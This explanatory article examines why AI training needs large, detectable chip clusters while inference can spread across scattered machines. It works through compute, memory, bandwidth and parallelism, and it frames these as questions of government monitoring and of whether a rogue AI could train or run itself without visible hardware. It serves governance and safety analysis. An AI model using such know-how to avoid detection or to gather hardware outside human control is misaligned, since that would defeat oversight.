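# Why AI training needs visible clusters while inference can scatter across devices

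## What do training and running an AI model each ask of the hardware?

Developers train a large AI model once and then run it many times, and the two jobs place very different demands on hardware. Training a leading model has required thousands of specialized chips in one place, exchanging data many times a minute for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes a handful of chips for each copy, and the copies don't need to communicate with one another. AI governance researchers care about this difference because a site with thousands of chips is hard to hide, so governments can monitor it and, if necessary, shut it down. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls such sites "easily detectable" and warns that newer training methods, which need far less communication, may let developers do without them.

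### Weights, training steps and inference

A language model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, plus a fairly short program that combines them with an input. The input is text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The program turns the tokens into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, multiplying them at each layer by that layer's weights. This calculation, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token.

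Training searches for good values of the weights. It starts from random values and repeats one step hundreds of thousands of times. Each step begins with a forward pass over a batch of text, often millions of tokens long. The program compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually came next and summarizes the error as a single number, the loss. The backward pass then runs through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the effect that a small change in each weight would have on the loss. Finally, the weight update shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. When many chips share the batch, they have to combine their gradients before any of them can start the next step, so that they all start it with the same weights.

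Inference uses only the forward pass. The program uses the resulting probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs another forward pass for the next one. The weights don't change, so a thousand copies of the model can serve different users and stay identical without exchanging any data.

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, which comes first and usually takes the most computing, the model learns to predict text over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the updates adjust the weights to favor the better ones. Generating those attempts is inference, so a good part of the work in RL is inference. NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips in question, groups fine-tuning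 and RL together as post-training. It also points to the computing used for "reasoning", in which a finished model generates many intermediate tokens before it answers.

### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A forward pass takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token, because the program multiplies an input by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum.

The backward pass takes twice as much compute as the forward pass. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by engineers from Google DeepMind, derives the reason. Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by its weights W to produce Y = XW, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to Y. The backward pass computes XᵀG, the gradient used to update the weights, and GWᵀ, the gradient for the layer's input, which is needed to compute the previous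 layer's gradients. Each of these matrix multiplications is as large as the forward one, so training takes 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The weight update adds a little more, but it happens once per batch rather than once per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) already used this figure of 6 FLOP, and the field has relied on it since.

The rule ignores attention, the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model calculates that in a model whose layers are about 8,000 numbers wide, attention takes as much arithmetic as everything else combined at around 64,000 tokens. The rule also needs adjusting for the many recent models that are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks of weights. The amount of arithmetic in these models depends on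 the weights in use, but the hardware still has to hold all the weights.

A model from 2022 makes a convenient worked example. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a bigger model and more data. They trained over 400 models to find out, then tested the answer by building Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. The rules of thumb give:

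- Training: 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.
- Running: 2 × 70 billion = 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token generated.

The training figure is within about 2 percent of the 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP that Hoffmann and colleagues give for Gopher, the larger model whose training compute they aimed to match.

Training Chinchilla took as much arithmetic as generating 4.2 trillion tokens with it. A popular service can generate that many, so inference may well use more computing than training over a model's life. But inference consists of millions of small, independent jobs, while training is a single job in which every step depends on the last.

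Chinchilla's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter is no longer typical. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the ratio is the best choice only if the training budget is all that matters. A developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model for longer, since running it takes less compute per token. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) cites a report that Meta's Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the same formula, training it took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than ten times Chinchilla's total, but running it takes the same 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token.

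Converting these totals into hardware requires knowing how fast a chip is. The usual reference is NVIDIA's H100, released in 2022. NVIDIA lists its speed as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure relies on a method of skipping zeros. For ordinary arithmetic, the peak is about half that, or 990 trillion. At that peak, a single H100 would take almost 19 years to train Chinchilla. A thousand would take a week, or about 17 days at a more realistic 40 percent of peak.

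Analysts add up the computing power of different chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit equals one H100. NVIDIA's current Rubin chip performs 4,000 trillion ordinary 16-bit operations per second, so it counts as about four H100s at that precision. The conversion depends somewhat on the precision used, because newer chips have gained more speed at low precision than at 16 bits.

### Memory and links

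A fast chip is of little use unless the model's weights are stored close to it. Each chip has its own fast memory, 80 gigabytes (GB) on the standard H100. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model alone take up 140 GB, so the model needs two such chips. NVIDIA sells a paired version with 188 GB for models up to about this size. Storing the weights at 8 bits each reduces them to 70 GB.

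Inference needs some memory beyond the weights, mainly for stored results from the conversation so far. Training needs far more. The gradient has one entry per weight, which at 16 bits is another 140 GB, and the usual update rules also keep running averages for every weight. The backward pass also reuses intermediate results from the forward pass. *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that keeping all of these results would take 84 terabytes for a batch of 4 million tokens and a model 64 layers deep and 8,192 numbers wide, which is about 70 billion parameters. That is more than the combined memory of a thousand H100s. Developers avoid this by storing a fraction of the results and recomputing the rest, which takes extra arithmetic. *Transformer Math*, a guide from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, treats memory as the main requirement to plan for in training.

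A model that spans several chips depends on the interconnect, the links that carry data between them. Two properties of a link matter. Bandwidth is how much data it carries per second, and latency is how long a message takes to arrive. Chips sit in servers, typically eight H100s to a box, and bandwidth drops at each step away from the chip:

- Inside a server, each H100 can send 450 GB per second to its neighbours, according to *How to Think About GPUs for LLM Scaling* (2026). NVIDIA's advertised 900 GB per second counts both directions.
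- Between servers in a data centre, NVIDIA's H100 server has eight network ports of 400 gigabits per second. A byte is eight bits, so this is 50 GB per second for each chip.
- A median fixed connection in the United States downloads at 316 megabits per second and uploads at 68, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, an engineering society's write-up of speed tests from early 2026.

The weights of the example model make the gaps easier to picture.

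| Link | Bandwidth, one way | Time to move 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips in a server | 450 GB/s per chip | 0.3 seconds |
| Between servers in a data centre | 50 GB/s per chip | 3 seconds |
| US home connection, download | 0.04 GB/s | 1 hour |
| US home connection, upload | 0.009 GB/s | 4.5 hours |

Newer hardware has moved these boundaries but not removed them. NVIDIA's Rubin system connects 72 chips in one rack as tightly as the older server connected eight. Each chip has 3,000 GB per second of bandwidth within the rack, but only 450 GB per second on the network leading out of it.

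Latency is also lower inside a data centre, where messages take microseconds, than over the internet. *State of Internet Speed H1 2026*, from SpeedOf.Me, another speed-testing service, gives a median of 35 milliseconds for desktop connections. Better equipment can reduce that only so far. As Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI explained in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, signals in optical fibre travel at two-thirds of the speed of light, or 5 milliseconds per 1,000 kilometres, and every connection along the way adds a delay.

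A slow link delays inference only at the start, while the model downloads, but it delays training at every step. Someone with a home connection and the right chips can download the model in an hour and then run it for as long as they like, sending and receiving only text. In training, with batches of 4 million tokens, a thousand H100s at 40 percent of peak would finish a step of the Chinchilla example about every four seconds. If each machine at home held a full copy of the model and shared its whole gradient in the ordinary way, each step would wait four and a half hours for an upload.

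### What "visible" means

A training run counts as visible if people outside the project can notice it. They might notice it from the electricity it uses, the buildings that house it, the purchase of the chips, or the records of a company that rents them out.

Power use is the clearest of these signs. Kryś and colleagues put the largest training runs of 2025 well above 100 megawatts, which is about what 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. An eight-chip H100 server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA, or about as much as eight households. The pair of chips that can hold a 70-billion-parameter model draws up to 0.8 kilowatts, which is less than one household uses.

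Nearly all that power turns into heat, and the equipment for removing it sits outdoors. TechSpot reported that Epoch AI's analysts estimate a site's power use by identifying its cooling units in satellite images and counting the fans. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that combines these images with public permits and other open sources. One entry, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, estimates that a site in Nebraska had 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts as of September 2026. It marks the site's likely user, Google DeepMind, as speculative. Outsiders can measure such a site fairly well but still have to guess who uses it and for what purpose.

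The database also covers only part of the world's hardware. When it opened, its 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide, by Epoch AI's count. For smaller or scattered hardware, purchases and rental records matter more. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own data centres able to supply the computing for a leading model, even by combining several locations. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already log how heavily their customers use the machines and how much network traffic they generate.

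This applies to training runs at or near the frontier. The thousand H100s that could repeat Chinchilla's training in under three weeks would fill 125 servers and draw about 1.3 megawatts, roughly half a percent of the estimate for Omaha. Training that required a leading laboratory in 2022 would now be easy to overlook in satellite images, although someone would still have had to buy the chips and perhaps rent space for them.

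The same signs are relevant to an AI safety question about rogue AI, meaning an AI system that runs and acts outside the control of any person or organization. Would such a system have to expose itself by gathering a large cluster of chips in order to improve, or could it avoid this through decentralized training, which pools many owners' machines over the internet?

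## Why does ordinary training need its chips tied closely together?

Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Each H100 chip performed about 400 trillion operations per second, so a single chip would have needed 3,000 years. The model also could not have fit on one chip, since its weights alone take up 810 GB at 16 bits, about ten times the chip's memory. Meta therefore divided the work among up to 16,384 chips, in a layout described in its report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

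A developer can split the data, the weight matrices, the stack of layers, or the experts of a mixture-of-experts model across chips, and large runs combine several of these splits. Each split leaves chips with partial results that other chips need. How closely the chips must be linked depends on the size of those results and how often the chips must exchange them.

### Splitting the data

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and works on a different share of the batch. Each replica runs the forward and backward pass on its share to compute a gradient. The replicas then average their gradients before updating the weights, because that average is the gradient for the whole batch. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one machine had processed the entire batch.

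The pooling operation is called an all-reduce. In a common version, N chips form a ring and each cuts its gradient into N equal pieces. Every chip passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own version of that piece and passes the sum on. After N − 1 rounds, each chip holds the finished total for one piece. The finished pieces then travel round the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until every chip has all of them. In total, each chip sends 2(N − 1) pieces, each 1/N of the gradient, which adds up to 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient.

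That factor is 1 for two chips, 1.75 for eight and just under 2 for a thousand. Adding replicas therefore hardly increases the load on any one link, which is why data parallelism scales well in a data centre. But adding replicas never reduces the load either, so a participant has to send almost two full gradients per step even if its share of the batch is only one short document. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section, uploading the 140 GB gradient once over a median American home connection took four and a half hours. An all-reduce among many homes would take about nine hours per step.

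The ring can also save memory. In the usual arrangement, described in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), each chip updates only the weights whose gradient totals it holds at the halfway point, so no chip has to store the running averages for the whole model. In the second half, the chips pass around the new weights instead of gradients, so the traffic stays the same.

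### Splitting the model

Tensor parallelism divides the weight matrices inside each layer, so that eight chips might each hold an eighth of every matrix. Each chip multiplies its part and gets a partial sum of the layer's activations, the numbers passed to the next layer. The next multiplication needs the complete sum, so the chips first combine their partial sums in an all-reduce. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training*, count four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, or six if the developer recomputes activations to save memory. Chips can often send gradients while they compute something else, but they usually can't do that here, because they have nothing to compute until the sum arrives.

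Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a block of consecutive layers. Activations pass from one block to the next during the forward pass, and their gradients return during the backward pass. This takes little traffic, but it can leave chips idle, because a batch that moves through in one piece keeps only one block busy at a time. Developers therefore split the batch into microbatches and feed them in one after another. With P blocks and m microbatches, each chip is idle for (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m) of the time, or 48 percent with 16 blocks and 16 microbatches and 19 percent with 64 microbatches. Better schedules reduce this further. One postpones part of the backward pass to fill the gaps, which can remove the idle time entirely but needs more memory.

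Meta combined both methods with data parallelism to train Llama 3 405B. For most of the run, there were 128 replicas of the model, each spread across 128 chips. Each replica was divided into 16 blocks of layers, with each layer split across eight chips. The following traffic figures come from applying Li and colleagues' formulas to that layout, with 16-bit numbers and one 8,192-token sequence per microbatch.

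| Method | What travels | Exchanges per step | Sent by each chip per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism, 8 chips | Partial layer outputs | About 500 | 237 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism, 16 blocks | Activations between blocks | 32 | 9 GB |
| Data parallelism, 128 replicas | Gradients | 1 | 13 GB |

These figures are estimates, and the two lower ones are somewhat too small because Meta sent its gradients at 32 bits and used a pipeline schedule with extra crossings. Li and colleagues found an even more lopsided split in tests on models of 39 to 145 billion parameters, where tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99 percent of the traffic.

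A step of this run took about six seconds at the speed Meta achieved. Inside a server, at 450 GB per second, the tensor-parallel traffic takes half a second. Between servers, where each chip has 50 GB per second, the same traffic would take nearly five seconds, and the chips would spend most of that time waiting. Uploading it over a home connection would take almost eight hours. Latency alone would add about 18 seconds to each step, at the 35 milliseconds typical of a home connection for each of 500 exchanges.

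Meta therefore kept tensor parallelism inside the eight-chip server and ran pipeline parallelism between servers and data parallelism over the longest routes. It has since applied the same rule to whole buildings. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster in which messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack. Each replica stays in one building, and only gradients travel between buildings.

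In newer rack-sized systems, such as NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, tensor parallelism can extend across the 72 chips in a rack instead of the eight in a server. The links between racks are still much slower.

Mixture-of-experts models add expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips. At each expert layer, a small router picks the experts for every token. The chips send the token's activations to the chips holding those experts, then collect the results. Every chip may need to exchange data with every other, and the traffic pattern depends on the text, so engineers can't fully plan it in advance.

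The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model in this way. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market with slower links, and spread each set of experts over eight servers. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism because of its overhead. Communication still took about as long as computation, so the engineers devised a schedule that ran the two at the same time. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, because the links between servers had less than a third of the bandwidth of the links within them.

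Combining several methods of splitting the work reduces traffic between chips. Each method's traffic grows with the number of ways it divides the work, while the number of chips is the product of all the divisions. Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, used 4,096 chips by splitting the work 64 ways by data, eight by layer and eight within layers, which requires far less communication than splitting it 4,096 ways by any single method. Communication still takes substantial time, even in well-equipped data centres. Li and colleagues obtained a partner company's records for five models trained on 384 to 1,664 chips, and found that communication took up to 20 percent of each step for one model and up to 55 percent for another.

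### The same run over home connections

Suppose a developer ignored all this and trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 by plain data parallelism over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long the communication would take with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second:

- DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates.
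- For each update, a participant sends twice 671 billion numbers of 32 bits each. At 60 megabits per second, that takes about 8 days.
- 235,000 updates of 8 days each take about 5,000 years.

The conclusion does not depend much on the exact inputs. A gigabit connection and 16-bit gradients would cut the total to about 160 years. The calculation also favours the home user by assuming that every participant can hold the whole model, which takes 1.3 terabytes of fast memory at 16 bits. A single 50 GB per second port in a data centre would move the same data in under two minutes, and the chips of a replica split the gradient, so no port has to carry all of it.

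Epoch AI also calculated how large a model could be trained over a 60-megabit connection. If each synchronization may take no more than ten minutes, the limit is about 600 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the size of DeepSeek-V3. Training such a model on 20 tokens per parameter, in batches of a million tokens, would take 12,000 steps, so the participants would spend 83 days just exchanging gradients. Projects that do train over the internet avoid this by changing the method, either synchronizing far less often or compressing what they send.

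### Why bigger batches don't solve the problem

Replicas exchange gradients once per step, so using larger batches to take fewer steps reduces communication, up to a point. A batch is a sample of the training text, and its gradient estimates the direction that would reduce the loss on all of the text. With a small batch the estimate is noisy, so doubling the batch makes each step more useful and roughly halves the number of steps needed. Once the estimate is accurate, a larger batch improves it little and saves few steps. The batch size around which this happens is called the critical batch size.

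Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, use a formula that Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018. Let D_min be the least data that can bring a model to a given loss, and S_min the fewest steps. The critical batch size is B_crit = D_min/S_min, and training with batches of size B takes

D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit) tokens and S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B) steps.

At the critical batch size, the run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. At ten times that size, it needs 11 times the minimum data and 1.1 times the minimum number of steps. No batch size can reduce the number of steps below the minimum, S_min.

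If DeepSeek's batches of 63 million tokens were near the critical size, larger batches could at best have halved its 235,000 updates, and the home version would still take about 2,500 years. If the critical size were ten times as large, training would still need at least about 21,000 updates, which would take the home version nearly 500 years.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* and found that it grows over the course of a run. By starting with small batches and enlarging them during training, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to a slightly lower loss than the original run in 43 percent fewer steps. Bergsma and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found that the critical batch size also grows from smaller runs to larger ones, roughly with the square root of the amount of training data, whatever the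 size of the model. But S_min is the data divided by the critical batch size, so it also rises roughly with the square root of the data. A run with a hundred times the data can use batches ten times as large but still needs ten times as many steps.

In practice, the loss gets worse below a certain batch size, but the formula implies that the smallest possible batch always makes the best use of data. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, proposed a replacement that treats batch size and number of steps as separate terms, and fitted it to 246 training runs. Under this formula, the best batch size grows slightly faster than the square root of the data and the number of steps grows slightly slower, so larger runs still need more synchronizations.

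### Limits inside the data centre

Batch size also limits how far training can scale, even with the best available links. A developer who wants a bigger run in the same three months has to add chips, and each chip then gets a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication. Multiplying two matrices of width d takes about 2d³ operations but requires reading and writing only 3d² numbers. Halving d cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data movement only to a quarter. As the pieces shrink, the chips eventually spend more time fetching numbers than multiplying them. For an H100 working at 8 bits, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the break-even point at matrices about 900 numbers wide. Larger batches would keep the pieces big, but beyond the critical batch size they waste computation.

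Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modeled all these overheads, including traffic between chips, and concluded that a three-month run starts to lose efficiency badly above 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, gives the figure as 2 × 10^28 FLOP, several hundred times the training compute of Llama 3 405B.

A developer willing to waste chips could scale up further, until latency made a larger run impossible. A model with N parameters, trained on 20N tokens in batches of B tokens, takes 20N/B steps. In each step, the data pass forward and back through every layer, with two matrix multiplications per layer in each direction and a message after each multiplication. A step therefore takes at least four times the number of layers times the latency. With 120 layers, batches of 4 million tokens and a latency of 9 microseconds, the largest model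 that could be trained in three months would have about 400 trillion parameters and require 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Adding chips doesn't raise this limit, because it doesn't make the messages arrive sooner.

For a run over the internet, with latency of 35 milliseconds instead of 9 microseconds, the same formula lowers the ceiling to roughly 100 billion parameters. That would still be a large model, so bandwidth limits ordinary training over home connections more than latency does.

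The estimate of 2 × 10^28 FLOP dates from 2024, and its most important assumption now looks too cautious. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows with the cube root of the amount of data. A few days before their paper came out, Hanlin Zhang and colleagues published measurements showing growth close to the square root. When Epoch AI put that result into the model, the point at which efficiency falls moved up to about 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Bergsma and colleagues later found nearly the same growth rate with a different training setup, so the higher figure is better supported. It is still a long extrapolation, because their largest models had only a few billion parameters. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a gigawatt data centre, enough for a frontier run at the time, could reach about 3 × 10^27 FLOP. That is about a seventh of the older limit and a thousandth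 of the newer one.

### Waiting for the slowest chip

Every replica needs the pooled gradient before it can start the next step, so the whole run can go only as fast as its slowest replica. Lin, Jiang and colleagues studied this at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025). They used records of 3,079 training jobs from the first five months of 2024, each on at least 128 chips, to simulate how fast each job would have run if equivalent operations had all taken the same time. Delays from slow workers made 42.5 percent of the jobs at least 10 percent slower.

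One slow chip delays every level of the layout. It holds up the chips that share its layers, their block holds up the pipeline, and that replica holds up all the others when they pool gradients. At ByteDance, unevenly divided work caused more delays than faulty machines, which caused few. For instance, some microbatches contained longer documents, or the last block of layers had more to compute. These jobs ran on matching chips and a network with capacity to spare. Volunteers' computers, with different chips and connections, would be much more uneven from the start.

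Failures are worse than delays because a single failed chip can force the entire job to restart from its last saved state. Over 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and traced 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The individual chips were fairly reliable, since 419 interruptions across 16,384 chips is about one per chip every six years. Automation handled nearly all of the restarts, and Meta still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training.

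That approach works poorly on larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would fail every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart, leaving 44 percent of the time for training. In their system, when a chip breaks, only its replica goes offline, and the others continue with a slightly smaller batch. When the replica returns, it copies the current weights from the others and contributes a gradient of zero for the step it missed. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut the stall to 3 minutes, which would raise the share of time spent training to 80 percent. Experiments on 256 chips found no significant harm to the finished model. Large developers therefore already have their own reasons to make training tolerate missing replicas, although each replica here contains thousands of chips.

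Restarting everything after a failure remains common practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes power problems that took out the entire fleet and broken network cards that left the job hanging until a timer killed it. Any failure in the training part of the system required a coordinated restart, but engineers could repair a failed inference machine on the spot while training continued.

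## Why can inference be spread over many machines, and where does that stop?

Inference requests share only the model's fixed weights. Each request has its own conversation text and stored results for earlier tokens, so an operator can put a full copy of the model on each machine and send each request to any free copy. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls this request-level parallelism. Because no machine needs another's results, engineers can repair a broken one while the others keep running.

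Twice as many copies of a model can serve twice as many requests, wherever the machines running them are. The machines don't have to match, since a slow one delays only the users it serves.

Each copy also needs very little internet bandwidth. A token of English is roughly four characters, so a copy that produces 100 tokens per second sends about 400 bytes per second. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers capping the links between machines at 100 kilobits per second as an arms-control measure. That would cripple ordinary training, but each link could still carry about 3,000 tokens of text per second.

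What can't be divided so easily is the copy itself. The smallest independent unit is whatever hardware holds all of the weights.

### How much memory one copy takes

At 16 bits per weight, a model needs 2 GB of memory for every billion parameters. Quantization reduces this by storing each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the usual methods divide the weights into small blocks and store a scale factor for each block, which spreads the 16 values over that block's range. The rounding makes the model somewhat less accurate, and the loss usually grows quickly below 4 bits.

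Developers can limit the damage by rounding the weights during training, so that the model adapts to the rounding. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the documentation for a Chinese model with downloadable weights, describes doing this from the fine-tuning stage onward. The model's normal format is 4 bits.

The table gives the memory for the weights alone and the least hardware that holds them. An eight-chip H100 server has 640 GB.

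| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 8 billion parameters | 16 GB: one 24 GB gaming card | 8 GB: a laptop with 16 GB | 4 GB: most laptops |
| Medium, 70 billion | 140 GB: two H100s | 70 GB: one H100 | 35 GB: two gaming cards |
| Kimi K2.6, 1 trillion | 2,000 GB: four H100 servers | 1,000 GB: two H100 servers | 500 GB: one H100 server |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB: nine H100 servers | 2,800 GB: five H100 servers | 1,400 GB: three H100 servers |

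Actual model files are slightly larger than these sums. *Kimi K2.6*, Local AI Master's guide for people who run models themselves, lists the 4-bit version of that model at about 520 GB, which still fits on one H100 server.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest model whose weights anyone can download. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active for any one token. Processing a token therefore takes about 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP, only 1.5 times as much as the 70-billion-parameter model needs, but the weights take 40 times as much memory. The Chinese news site ITHome pointed out when the weights were released that no gaming computer comes close to holding them.

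A new enough server can hold the whole model. K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters as K3, whose released files total 1.56 terabytes because some of the weights stay at 16 bits. According to a user's guide on Moonshot AI's download page, the smallest practical NVIDIA setup for K3 is one server with eight B300 chips, which have 2.3 terabytes of memory between them. With the slightly older B200, it takes 16 chips. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses K3 further by storing the experts at 2.5 bits per weight, so it fits on a single server of eight H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory.

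### Splitting one copy over slow links

An operator without enough fast memory can keep the weights in a computer's ordinary memory, or on its disk, and load each layer onto the chip just before using it. This is called offloading, and it is slow because all the weights have to cross the connection to the chip again for every token. Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), in *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, calculated the best possible speed for OPT-175B, Meta's 175-billion-parameter model. Its weights take up 350 GB and the connection carries 31.5 GB per second, so each token takes at least 11 seconds.

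Their alternative was to leave the weights where they are and move the activations. The machines form a pipeline, as in training, but without a backward pass or any gradients to combine. The last machine produces a token and sends it back to the first.

A single activation vector per token travels between two machines. In OPT-175B, this vector is 12,288 two-byte numbers, or about 25 kilobytes. A median American home connection can upload it in 3 milliseconds.

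Latency is more of a problem. In training, a whole document goes through the layers in one pass, because all of its tokens are known in advance. When a model generates text, each token depends on the ones before it, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 trips through all the machines. With eight machines and 35 milliseconds per hop, each token takes at least 0.28 seconds and the answer takes almost five minutes. Tensor parallelism would be much slower because it needs two exchanges in every layer, which would add at least 5.6 seconds per token in an 80-layer model.

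This is why Tong and colleagues' scheduling software, also called Parallax, splits a model over as few machines as possible and keeps each copy within one region. It uses any remaining machines for more copies. In tests on volunteers' machines with models of up to tens of billions of parameters, it produced 1.58 times as much text on average as earlier systems for such networks.

The first well-known system of this kind was *Petals* (2022). Volunteers each hosted some of the layers of BLOOM-176B, then one of the largest open models, and a user's computer looked for a chain of hosts that together held every layer. *An Explorative Study on Distributed Computing Techniques in Training and Inference* (2025) reports that it ran at about one token per second on consumer graphics cards. That was slow for a chatbot but up to ten times faster than offloading.

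Volunteers can switch off their machines at any moment, and when a host disappears, its stored results for the conversation are lost. Borzunov and colleagues solved this by having the user's computer keep a copy of every vector it sends to each host. When a host fails, the user's computer finds another one with the same layers and sends it the saved vectors, which the new host uses to rebuild the lost results. The other hosts don't have to repeat any work. For 2,048 tokens of OPT-175B, the saved vectors total 50 megabytes, which would take six seconds to upload from a typical American home.

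### What a 2026 system achieves

*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, April 2026) presented BloomBee, an extension of Petals. In the paper's tests of a 30-billion-parameter model split across three gaming cards, communication took 18 percent of the time when the cards were in a data centre and 57 percent when they were in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania.

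BloomBee attacks this in several ways:

- It can move the stored results of conversations from the graphics card to the computer's ordinary memory. Each card then has room for more layers, and the chain needs fewer machines. In one test, two cards could do the work of three.
- A planner measures every machine and link, then decides how many layers each machine gets. A machine with a very slow connection may get none.
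- It divides a batch of requests into smaller groups, so that a card can work on one group while the results for another are in transit.
- It compresses the activations without losing any information. Each 16-bit number consists of two bytes, and the first bytes are much more repetitive than the second, so storing them separately makes them easier to compress. For a batch of 32 requests, this reduced the data per hop from 416 kB to 313 kB.

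Another technique, speculative decoding, reduces the number of trips. A small model on the user's computer guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. Each guess needs its own activation vector, so the method reduces latency but uses more bandwidth. It raised output by 12.5 percent on data-centre links and by 1 percent at 500 megabits per second. At 250 megabits per second it reduced output, so BloomBee turns it off on slow links.

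Chen and colleagues first tested the system on one cluster, slowing down its links to imitate the internet. With 32 requests at a time and none of these techniques, the 30-billion-parameter model generated 104 tokens per second at 45 gigabits per second and 95 at 250 megabits. Cutting the bandwidth by a factor of 180 reduced output by only 9 percent. Even at 20 megabits, BloomBee generated 67 tokens per second, 1.76 times as many as Petals.

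Those tests slowed the links without adding distance, so they largely leave out the latency of real distances. A more informative test used a chain of three chips, one each in California, New Jersey and Canada, connected at 280 to 643 megabits per second. BloomBee generated 108 tokens per second on that chain, while Petals generated 89.

That output was divided among 32 requests, so each received about 3.4 tokens per second. By comparison, the guide to K3 quotes tests in which a single tightly linked system running a far larger model gave each user 118 tokens per second, or 370 with speculative decoding. Chen and colleagues accept the slow replies and intend BloomBee for work that nobody is waiting for, such as processing large collections of documents.

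Their largest model had 65 billion parameters and was spread over four machines with two cards each. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes software for bigger models. It runs a model locally if it fits, forwards the request to another machine that already has the model, or splits the model by layers across several machines. The largest model in its catalogue has 235 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

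### A 10-trillion-parameter model on twenty servers

For still larger models, a rough calculation comes from Hjalmar Wijk of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. It appears in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies* on the forum LessWrong, where the discussion was about AI agents that acquire their own hardware. Wijk assumed a sparse model with 10 trillion parameters, a quarter of them active for each token, and servers connected at 1 GB per second. The calculation goes as follows:

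- At 8 bits, the weights take 10 terabytes. Twenty H100 servers have 12.8 terabytes, so the model fits, with some room left over.
- Wijk assumed activation vectors of 32,768 numbers. At one byte each, that is about 32 kB per token, so a link of 1 GB per second can carry at most about 30,000 tokens per second. Wijk halved this to 15,000 to allow for imperfect use of the link.
- Each token takes 2 × 2.5 trillion = 5 × 10^12 FLOP. Divided among twenty servers, that is 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP per server.
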